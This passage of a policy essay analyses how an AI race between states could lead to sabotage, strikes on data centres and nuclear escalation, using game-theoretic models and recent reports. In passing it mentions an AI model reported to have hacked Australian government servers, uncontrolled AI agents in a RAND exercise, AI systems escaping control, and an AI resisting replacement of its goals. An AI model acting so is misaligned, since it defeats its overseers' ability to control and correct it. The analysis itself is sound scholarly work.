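A government could also attack because it wrongly thought its arsenal would not survive. Mueller argues that the actual pace and consequences of AI progress matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed another of the essays, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war over a peace they thought would ruin them. He thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race for AGI might feel much the same.

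The revised RAND paper points to a dilemma, noticed by Import AI, for people who want politicians to take AI seriously. Officials who know nothing about powerful AI cannot prepare for it, but they become more likely to attack if experts convince them that it will bring explosive growth and military dominance. The problem is acute for MAIM, because it relies on a belief in superintelligence that also gives leaders a motive for sabotage.

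Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AI could do for its military power. The American government might achieve little by following this advice, because AI companies' claims get much more attention and the companies use dramatic forecasts to attract investment.

In RAND's simulated crises, participants play senior American officials who discuss an AI emergency and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one such exercise, Two Moonshots, in which players who saw an advantage in being first favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's prediction, but it is weak evidence about real governments because the players faced no real retaliation. The players' beliefs may also not have caused their choices, since someone who is already hawkish may be quicker both to see a race and to recommend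 force.

An official who was certain that a rival was months from superintelligence might still oppose an attack, because the rival would rebuild or because the attack might start a nuclear war. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster, but the United States never bombed China's nuclear sites. Mueller observes that wars between states are rare even though states and leaders have always had plenty of animosity, and sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

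### Are threats against hundreds of sites credible?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that either superpower could credibly threaten to destroy the other's AI industry, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites. The victim would see an attack that large as the start of a major war. To make the threat credible, a government would have to convince its rival that it would accept that war over a computing project.

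The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. The simulated strikes on computing hardware had to hit only several dozen sites to cause a delay of at least a year. But even several dozen strikes on a nuclear power's territory would be unprecedented. As Mueller writes in the later essay, crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks".

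A small risk of nuclear retaliation may be enough to discourage an attack like this, so the defender does not need to promise it. If the attacker values stopping the rival's project at 100 and avoiding a nuclear war at 10,000, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of nuclear war exceeds 1 per cent. If the attack would only delay the project, and the attacker values the delay at 20, the limit is 0.2 per cent.

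These limits rise with the value of stopping the project. A government that expected the rival's success to mean its own destruction might value stopping the project at 5,000, and would then accept up to a 50 per cent risk of nuclear war.

Despite their doubts about preventive war, Rendall and colleagues argue that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 150 kilometres from Florida. President Kennedy demanded their removal even though the Soviets already had missiles that could reach the United States.

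The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a state might confront a rival over its AI project, but not that it would bomb the rival's data centres. Kennedy considered an air strike but chose a naval blockade, and the crisis ended in a bargain. A government that followed this example might cut off the rival's supply of chips, put its own forces on alert, and demand that the rival stop a particular training run. Kennedy could show the world photographs of the missiles, which everyone recognised as weapons, but a president who wanted to justify a similar confrontation over AI might have only an intelligence assessment that research at a private company was now mostly automated.

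Fearon's account of nuclear crises helps explain why the weaker side might still win such a confrontation. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won conflicts between great powers. With nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, these conflicts resemble auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. A rival that thinks it is fighting for survival would probably bid higher than a leader protecting only a company's profits. But if the leader also thinks its survival depends on the project, the bidding could become extremely dangerous. So a country's nuclear arsenal can make it safe enough to tolerate a rival's AI project and also give it the means to demand that the project stop.

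A threat might be more believable if several states made it together to enforce a rule they had agreed on. Brundage wants states to define safety and security standards for AI development and enforce them mainly through incentives and sanctions. A coalition would threaten military or similar action only in extreme cases, such as a state removing human oversight from high-risk AI research. The target would know in advance what it had to avoid. The main difficulty is that the target would be one of the great powers whose agreement had made the rule meaningful.

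A war over Taiwan could lead to missile strikes on data centres, even if it did not begin over AI. China claims the island, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war, because both superpowers would care even more who controlled its chip factories.

### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that commercial computing sites can become targets in a war, even when a company from a nuclear-armed country owns them. They are weak evidence about preventive attacks, because Iran was already fighting the United States and the buildings it hit were in two smaller states without nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow American AI research.

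A few months later, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, proposed that the United States prepare for attacks with this aim. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026. The report recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also suggests preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

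Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages from the report about what a "laggard state" could do if its rival reached AGI first. Such a state could use infiltrators or hackers to sabotage the rival's systems, and Stokes thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The report itself also raises the idea of bombing data centres, which it says "can be bombed with conventional munitions". It lists preventive strikes before China had AGI among the options to consider, and says that planners would have to weigh the danger of a general war.

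At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Officials could learn which facts would matter in a crisis by working backwards from the technology, Stokes said, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. Neither the report nor these remarks called for an attack now.

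The rest of the report gives reasons for caution. CNAS says that building AGI would not automatically make a state geopolitically dominant, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, and may never become that community's main goal. CNAS also acknowledges that AGI may not arrive at a single recognisable moment. If so, participants in an exercise on when to intervene might be unable to name a date.

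William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, said that attacking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Such an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers. The objection applies most clearly to missile strikes and is weaker against the espionage and diplomacy that Stokes also wanted officials to consider.

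Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, responded on 5 September. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reports in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) that he called for China to treat any American military attack on data centres in mainland China as a declaration of war. He wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States, and to strengthen its nuclear arsenal. He said that he did not want a war, and that an opponent would hold back only if it believed an attack would have extremely severe consequences for it.

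Hu is a commentator and does not speak for the Chinese government, so his article is poor evidence of what Beijing would do. But it is a plain example of deterrence by punishment, with a threatened response far larger than the original attack. It is uncertain whether China would bomb American cities or bases over a ruined data centre, but an American president could not rule it out. The threat covers military attacks and leaves open how China would respond to a computer intrusion. Stokes had already suggested that cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation. Both points make secret sabotage look safer than a military attack.

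### How secret sabotage could escalate

Small and secret attacks are also the hardest to deter. A state that expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear retaliation, and Mueller adds that if a state has almost nothing to lose by attacking, even a tiny chance of success may make the attempt worthwhile. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a set of mathematical games to model two states racing towards AGI. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and the option of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Two governments may therefore sabotage each other regularly even if both dread a war.

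When a large training run fails, the state running it has to judge whether a rival sabotaged it. If one run in ten fails because of ordinary faults and a rival ruins another one in fifty, the chance that the rival caused a given failure is one in six. If officials come to believe, perhaps during a quarrel over Taiwan, that the rival ruins one run in five, they will put that chance at two in three. The government is then much more likely to retaliate for what may have been a software bug, even though its engineers' evidence may be no better than before.

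A state may also blame the wrong attacker. On the second day of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had belonged to the Chinese military, Beijing would have had to judge whether an American company had lost control of its software or the US government was using the company as cover.

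RAND ran an exercise on a similar problem four times. Participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack of unclear origin, which turned out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controlled. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible was a key need for shaping the response abroad. That takes time, and a president under pressure to act within hours might have to choose a response before investigators had an answer.

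Even a government that identifies the attacker correctly can misunderstand the purpose of the attack. Hackers who cut the power to a data centre to spoil a training run may also black out a nearby air base, which the victim could see as the start of an assault on its armed forces. An intrusion into a military network is just as ambiguous, because the methods used to spy on a command system can also help to disable it. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis even if the fears were unfounded.

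Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to leave leaders less time to think, because it would speed up the automation of warfare. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find such a system attractive. They also worry about large-scale deception, including by third parties. For example, a terrorist group might forge evidence that one superpower had attacked the other.

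Fearon suggests that some of this confusion could be useful. If neither side knows whether hackers have got into its military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, and both have a reason not to start one. This would restrain a government that was planning a large attack more than one that thought it was already under attack.

Mueller cites historical research to argue that wars do not start by accident. Leaders choose to fight, even if they choose badly. Escalation can still be unplanned, because each government may choose only a limited response. In one hypothetical case, China sabotages an American training run. The United States finds the intruders and cuts the power to a Chinese data centre, unaware that a radar station uses the same supply. China loses some of its radar coverage and disperses its mobile missiles to protect them. Nobody considers going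 to war until American satellites detect the missiles leaving their bases and the president's advisers debate whether to strike before the missiles disappear.

Each act of sabotage may look safe when a government judges it separately. If a single operation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off a sequence like this one, most officials would probably approve it. After thirty such operations, the chance that at least one has set it off is about 14 per cent. If the other side has also carried out thirty, the chance rises to about 26 per cent.

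## Would the threat of sabotage slow the race or speed it up?

Governments would have little reason to risk escalation unless sabotage, or the threat of it, benefited them. Defenders of sabotage, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, mainly hope to gain time, because they expect the threat to hold back bids for dominance for some years.

Critics expect the threat of sabotage to speed up the race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the huge advantage of finishing first turns "a stalemate into a sprint". A leader that fears sabotage can hide its project, harden it against attack, and hurry to finish before anyone intervenes. Hurrying would mean less testing, so the threat could bring superintelligence sooner and make it more dangerous.

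Both predictions assume that major powers "will not sit idly by" if they think an adversary is developing something that could give it a decisive advantage, as Aguirre (2025) puts it in *Keep the Future Human*. They could respond either by attacking the adversary's project or by speeding up their own.

### When the reasons for racing are reasons not to race

*The Manhattan Trap* examines what follows from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman defend neither belief, but argue that a state that holds both should not race.

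An advantage that large would give rivals good reason to attack before the project was complete. It would also have to come from very fast improvement in the leader's AI, because slow improvement would let rivals catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves engineers little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that escaped could, by assumption, defeat the world's strongest armies. Even if the engineers kept control, the few people in command could probably overpower their own country's legislature and courts, so an American victory meant to protect democracy might end it.

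So Katzke and Futerman think each state would much rather both sides held back than both raced. They illustrate this with the payoffs below. Each cell gives the state's payoff first and its rival's second, the reverse of the order in the original.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it can expect a payoff of 10 for holding back too and 2 for racing. If it expects the rival to race, it can expect 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It would become a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rose from 2 to 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so even complete trust would not stop the race.

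In the trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with far from perfect verification. But the threshold rises with the prize for racing alone, and would be one half if that prize were 9 instead of 2.

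They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds, because that is the smaller risk. But if American agencies could sabotage three in five Chinese attempts, the 20 per cent would fall to 8, and the United States would do better to wait. The ability to sabotage a rival can therefore slow down the state that has it as well as the rival.

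According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a state could race without seriously risking a great-power conflict only if one of three conditions held, and each has a drawback. First, its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the state would have no foreign competitor to beat. Second, it might keep the project secret, but something that large would be hard to hide. Third, its rivals might be so confident of winning that they saw no need to attack, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

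Keeping spies out also creates a problem, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the leader's results have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Concentrating a project in one closely guarded place could also leave it more exposed to a single military strike.

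A leader could try to calm its rivals by letting them inspect the project. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. This trade-off is mildest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and when the economy and armed forces do not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet rely on the finished product.

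That was easier to believe in December 2024, when they wrote. By late 2026, AI was clearly speeding up research at Anthropic, which also sells its models to ordinary businesses, so inspectors looking for a dangerous project there would have to search a working company. The threat of sabotage makes the trade-off even harsher, because inspectors who learn how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learn how to disable it.

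### Deploying first when both sides share the risk

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that even an enormous risk of disaster would not restrain a race. "Preemption" here means deploying an AI system before a rival does, and the model does not include attacks.

Two states are close to finishing. Write V for the value of a working system to its owner, I for the cost of building it, π for the probability that it stays under control, and D for the harm that each state suffers if it does not. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

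πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state gets no share of the prize but suffers the same disaster if the system fails, so it expects

−(1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first if the upper expression is larger than the lower one. The term (1 − π)D appears in both and cancels, leaving πV > I, so the state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. Even a disaster a thousand times worse would lower both payoffs by the same amount and leave the decision unchanged.

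In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike keeps the peace, which Tan values at zero. A first strike is worthwhile only if its expected value is above zero, so the harm from failure, D, still counts. If π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, the prize must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π = 0.6 and I = 1, the two thresholds are as follows.

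| Harm to each side from disaster (D) | Prize needed to deploy AI first | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 68.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 668.3 |

The right-hand column also shows the prize at which deploying the AI system becomes worthwhile in itself, because the formula is the same. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. With a prize of 20 and a D of 100, the state that goes first can expect −29 and the state that goes second −40, so each hurries to be first.

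Fear of disaster can even make a state race faster if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has a 60 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has only a 50 per cent chance. With D at 100 and a prize worth nothing, it would still rather deploy first, because it expects −41 from its own system and −50 from its rival's.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. But if both states can wait and get zero, the disaster no longer cancels out. With a prize of 20, a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −29 by deploying. If both hurry and each has an even chance of finishing first, each expects −35, which is better than the −40 it would get by waiting while its rival hurried. This is the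 trust dilemma of *The Manhattan Trap* with different numbers. The larger D is, the larger the prize must be for a state to deploy against a rival that is willing to wait.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that can either race or pause to make their systems safe. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but if that state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses might still win. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

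For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If the technological uncertainty doubles, the upper threshold falls to about 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less. On this reasoning, a race would become harder to stop as the route to superintelligence became clearer.

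Tan reaches a different conclusion about fear from Roussel and colleagues, mainly because they disagree about whether a state makes the world safer by slowing down. Slowing down makes the world safer if the other state might also slow down or if the slower state might still win, but it has no effect if a reckless rival is certain to finish first.

### How sabotage changes the incentive to hurry

Neither model includes sabotage, but Tan shows that a penalty that only the leader bears does not cancel out. With the same numbers as before, a penalty of 10 for the leader if its system goes wrong raises the deployment threshold from 1.7 to 8.3.

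Sabotage can work in a similar way. Tan's race can be extended with a probability s that the other side disables the leader's project, in which case nobody deploys and the leader has wasted I. The threshold then becomes I/((1 − s)π). If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, the prize has to be about 17 before a state goes first, ten times as much as without sabotage. If the saboteurs also impose a punishment of 10 whenever they succeed, the prize has to be about 167. D still drops out, because stopping a dangerous project spares both sides equally. But a state again risks a loss by moving first, and it will wait if that loss is large enough. This supports the defenders' prediction.

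However, the leader can influence s. Suppose its rivals have a 10 per cent chance of disabling the project each month it runs. The leader can work carefully for twelve months, with a 60 per cent chance of controlling the finished system, or rush for six months, with a 50 per cent chance.

| | Careful project | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes | 28% | 53% |
| Leader finishes and keeps control | 17% | 27% |
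| Leader finishes and loses control | 11% | 27% |

Without the threat of sabotage, the leader would choose the careful project, which has a 60 per cent chance of keeping control, compared with 50 per cent for a sprint. The threat makes it sprint instead, as the critics predict. Yet the total risk of losing control falls from 40 per cent to 27 per cent, because the rivals stop nearly half of the sprints. This benefit lasts only if the stopped projects stay stopped, and sabotage would probably only delay most large projects. A leader that rebuilt and sprinted again after every attack would eventually finish, with a 50 per cent chance of losing control, which is worse than the 40 per cent risk without the threat.

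Hendrycks and Khoja propose a narrower threat, against especially risky methods only, which partly addresses this problem. In the example, if rivals attacked only sprints, the careful project would give the leader a 60 per cent chance of success and the sprint only 27 per cent, so the leader would do better to be careful. But rivals would have to tell the two kinds of project apart from abroad, and the leader would have to believe that they would leave a careful project alone. A leader whose careful project had already suffered an attack would probably hurry next time.

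Hiding the project is another way to lower s, but Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security measures could put off the best researchers. Secrecy also keeps out independent experts who might notice a dangerous mistake. A leader that both hides and hurries may lose more safety than one that only hurries.

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end, the same information could cause a panicked sprint. A trailing state that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system of its own before it lost everything.

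MAIM has an advantage over monitoring alone, because at that moment the trailing state could sabotage the leader's project instead of releasing a system it did not trust. But the sabotage would have to work quickly, and a leader that knew its rival was watching would have even more reason to rush the last stage.

### Deterrence compared with racing

*Against racing to AGI* compares the two strategies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume, then revise them. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation.

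| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, and the bottom row is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs. The decisive change in that order comes at the last step, which gives joint restraint extra value because both cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers of AI. A reader who doubts that rivals can cooperate, or that deterrence is reasonably safe, need not accept that step.

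They want more time because if AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails one. New laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much.

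They also argue that a state that races gives its rivals a reason to race. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many companies still published their models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Public threats of sabotage could help change that, because a government that hears that its rival would attack a data centre to stop superintelligence may conclude that superintelligence is worth having.

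Deterrence, however, addresses the main reason for racing. A state that can reliably disable its rival's project has less need to finish its own first, so mutual deterrence is meant to slow both sides down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think any time gained would be worth more if states used it to cooperate, for example on safety research and verification.

Their support for deterrence is nevertheless guarded. Algorithms and chips would keep improving during a standoff, until developers no longer needed the huge data centres that make projects easy to find. Deterrence could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently. They could not determine whether deterrence or a race carried the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and cooperation is the only strategy they firmly recommend.

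Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are particularly worried about what would happen if better security ended covert sabotage and left rivals able to threaten only missile strikes. They imagine a government that mistakenly believes a data centre is training the most advanced system yet, perhaps because the other side has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the government might fire on the data centre and risk a nuclear war.

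This could happen even if only one nuclear power lost its covert options, since that power might see no other way to protect itself. Covert options may already be weaker than MAIM's supporters assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces.

A leader might also doubt that anyone would fire missiles at a nuclear power over a data centre. It would then consider itself safe once it had shut out hackers, so it would have a strong incentive to do this early. Some of the money for security would come out of its research budget, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and that would slow it down for a while, but afterwards it could race with little fear of interference.

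### The assumptions that decide between them

The speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, probably matters most. If takeoff lasts several years, rivals have many chances to intervene, and a sprint that saves a few months gains the leader little. If AI improves itself so quickly that the process ends before rivals can discover and disable it, sabotage comes too late. This is a problem for MAIM because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a decisive advantage is much more likely to come from very rapid improvement. Sabotage may therefore have the least time to work when rivals most want it.

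The size of the lead has mixed effects on the race. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race greatest when two states are level. A clear leader has room to pause, but the state behind may cut corners to overtake it. Sabotage can erase a small lead, so the threat of it might persuade the leader to give up a bid for dominance as hopeless, or to hurry to finish while it is still ahead. A leader two years ahead could lose six months and stay in front, so it would have less reason to do either. Hostility between the two states would add to the pressure to race by making defeat seem worse.

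The threat of sabotage deters a leader only if rivals can both see what its project is doing and disable it easily. If they can see the project but can disable it only with missiles, they must choose between risking war and letting the leader finish. If they can disable it easily but can't tell what it is doing, they will sometimes attack harmless work, and the leader will learn that restraint does not protect it. Barnett and Scher judge that projects are currently both visible and vulnerable, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

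A stalemate is most plausible while progress depends on enormous new data centres, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. It is much less plausible once a company has the chips it needs and its AI systems are doing the research. Progress would then be faster and harder to see from outside, and those systems could help keep saboteurs out. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow the race for several years but speed up its last few months, when a rushed decision would do the most harm.

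## Does the prospect of permanently fixed values make attack more tempting?

A government in an AI race usually worries about the people who would command its rival's finished system. If the system were instead a sovereign with permanently fixed values, the government would have to judge both how far behind it was in the race and how a system with those values would treat the government's own people.

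### Permanence and hostility in the bargaining model

The bargaining model of preventive war can separate the effect of permanence from the effect of hostility. Powell did not design it for AI sovereigns, so everything that follows from applying it to them is an inference. A declining side attacks if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δu

where p is the share of the total it expects to win by fighting, c is the cost of fighting, δ is the weight of the later period, and u is what the strong side will then leave it.

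Permanence raises δ. If a sovereign will control resources for as long as civilisation lasts, concessions the leader makes in the months before switching it on are worth almost nothing by comparison. Hostile values lower u, possibly below zero, which would mean an outcome worse than getting nothing. For example, the sovereign might permanently persecute the losing side's people for their religion. Powell's model keeps u above zero, but that limit would not hold against a system with a decisive advantage.

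The table gives the declining side an even chance of winning a fight (p = 0.5).

| Case | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly fight (c = 0.45, δ = 0.9, u = 0) | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| The outcome is permanent (δ = 0.99) | 0.05 | 0.01 | Attack |
| The values are hostile (δ = 0.9, u = −1) | 0.05 | −0.80 | Attack |
| The values are hostile but fighting is ruinous (c = 1.5, δ = 0.9, u = −1) | −1.00 | −0.80 | Wait |
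| The outcome is permanent and acceptable (δ = 0.99, u = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.51 | Wait |

Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the declining side attack instead of wait, although the leader is no more hostile than before. If the declining side finds the leader's values acceptable, their permanence does no harm, and it would wait even if its losses from a fight were only 0.1.

Permanence alone is not enough to make a very costly war worthwhile. As δ approaches 1, the inequality reduces to p − c > u. A state with an even chance of winning would therefore accept getting nothing forever rather than fight a war that cost it more than half of what was at stake. A nuclear war would probably cost more than that, so the state would start one only if it expected something much worse than getting nothing. With u at −1 and δ at 0.9, it would fight at any cost below 1.3.

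The weight δ also depends on how much a government cares about the distant future. If it discounts each year by 5 per cent, everything after the fiftieth year carries only about 8 per cent of the total weight, and permanent domination seems hardly worse than fifty years of it. At 1 per cent a year, those later years carry about 61 per cent. Permanence therefore matters most to leaders who care about the coming centuries, perhaps because they see themselves as guardians of a faith or a civilisation, and may matter very little to a president focused on the next election.

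### How long could values last?

*What is lock-in?* gives the physicist Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in, which builds on Bostrom's idea of a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI is the singleton and its values do not change, those values are locked in. By this definition, a sovereign with fixed values locks in the world's future only if nobody can resist it. A rival strong enough to stay independent could therefore prevent lock-in without attacking the leader's data centres, although it might need AI almost as good as the leader's.

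Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to lock in an institution's values for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors understand the founding principles differently. A digital institution could store an exact description of its values in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, it could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assess whether this is feasible, not whether anyone will do it or how rivals would react.

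Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives another reason to expect a sovereign's values to last. An AI would usually achieve less of its current goal if somebody replaced that goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. Developers might keep some way to correct the system, but then its values would not be permanent, and rivals would worry again about whoever could make the corrections.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. If that leads to very rapid technological and industrial growth, many new ways of making arrangements last could arrive in quick succession. One of the newsletter's examples is the allocation of star systems. Even if the owners later traded or gave away some of them, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. A state that took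 no part in the first allocation could lose most of what it might have had without anyone attacking it.

A reader of the newsletter wondered whether values would stay fixed if several long-lived AI institutions had conflicting ones. The argument for very long lock-in is much weaker in that case, because each institution would face competitors able to damage or overthrow it.

### Why fixed values could provoke an attack

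Under a human government, even the losing side can hope for a change. Suppose a hostile government controls an obedient superintelligence and leaves its rival nothing. Each decade, there is a 20 per cent chance that a milder government replaces it and permanently concedes half of everything. After five decades, the chance that this has happened is about 67 per cent, so the rival's expected share is then about a third of the total. If the hostile government's values are instead built into a sovereign, the rival can expect nothing at any date, because no election, revolt or succession will help it.

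But a friendly government may also have hostile successors, so fixed values should make an attack more tempting only if the rival expects worse treatment under them than under a long series of governments.

A sovereign would also create a deadline. While an obedient system is running, a rival can still try to steal it, bargain with its owners or win over some of the officials who control it. If nobody can redirect a sovereign, the rival has to try these things before the developers switch it on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. A state that had no such agreement as the deadline approached might see sabotage as its last chance to influence the outcome.

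Some disagreements about values are also hard to settle by dividing things up. Two governments that both want territory in space can each take half. But suppose one believes digital minds are people, while the other intends to run billions of them as unpaid labour. The first government would regard this as slavery wherever it happened, so giving it half the galaxy would not remove its objection. Its u could stay below zero however large its share. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars. A permanent settlement of moral questions might be an exception, though nobody has shown that governments would go to war over one.

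*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a design for a powerful AI. One aim was to avoid giving people now alive a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions, so the design would leave out the programmers' own opinions. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence built this way would do roughly what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed.

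In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained how this might keep the peace by imagining a member of the Taliban arguing with a Swedish humanist. A compromise between their ideals might please neither, but each is convinced of being right and so can expect that people who knew more and thought more clearly would reach the same view. Both could therefore support the proposal with high hopes. In the model, u is what each side expects to get, so it can be high for both even though one of them must be wrong.

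The calming effect would not apply to everyone. A group might suspect that its members would give up their beliefs if they knew more, or that it would remain a minority whatever people learned. A ruling party might believe that its people would do well under such an AI but that the party itself would have no further role. The party decides whether to order an attack, so its own u may matter more than its people's.

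### Other people with a reason to interfere

If the country leading the race plans to make its AI a sovereign with its own values, even its allies lose the influence that treaties, trade and habits of consultation would give them over an obedient AI under national control. They might like the values better than an enemy would, but they could not argue about them afterwards. Smaller states that never hoped to win the race are in the same position, as are competing companies.

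The leading country's own citizens could also lose. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it, and adds that a hurried, secret project would leave the public no say. A further inference is that some citizens, perhaps including engineers on the project, might want to sabotage a system that was about to fix the values of its founders or the governing party permanently.

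Insiders have much less power than foreign states but much better access. Suppose a foreign agency has a 30 per cent chance of crippling a project, and each of fifty employees independently has a 1 per cent chance. The chance that somebody cripples it is then about 58 per cent. Nuclear weapons do not deter an employee, who risks prison but not a missile strike. Citizens can also go to court, strike, or give documents to a newspaper, and most would presumably try these before damaging anything.

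An attack does not necessarily become more likely when more states have a motive. Suppose each excluded state gains 100 if the project is stopped, an attacker loses 20, and one attack is enough. Each state would prefer that another attacked. If two states decide independently, the equilibrium leaves a 4 per cent chance that neither attacks. With ten states, the chance that none attacks is about 17 per cent, because each relies more on the others. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*. States could overcome it by sharing the loss or by agreeing that one of them would act, but a large conspiracy is harder to keep secret.

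### Why the values might matter little

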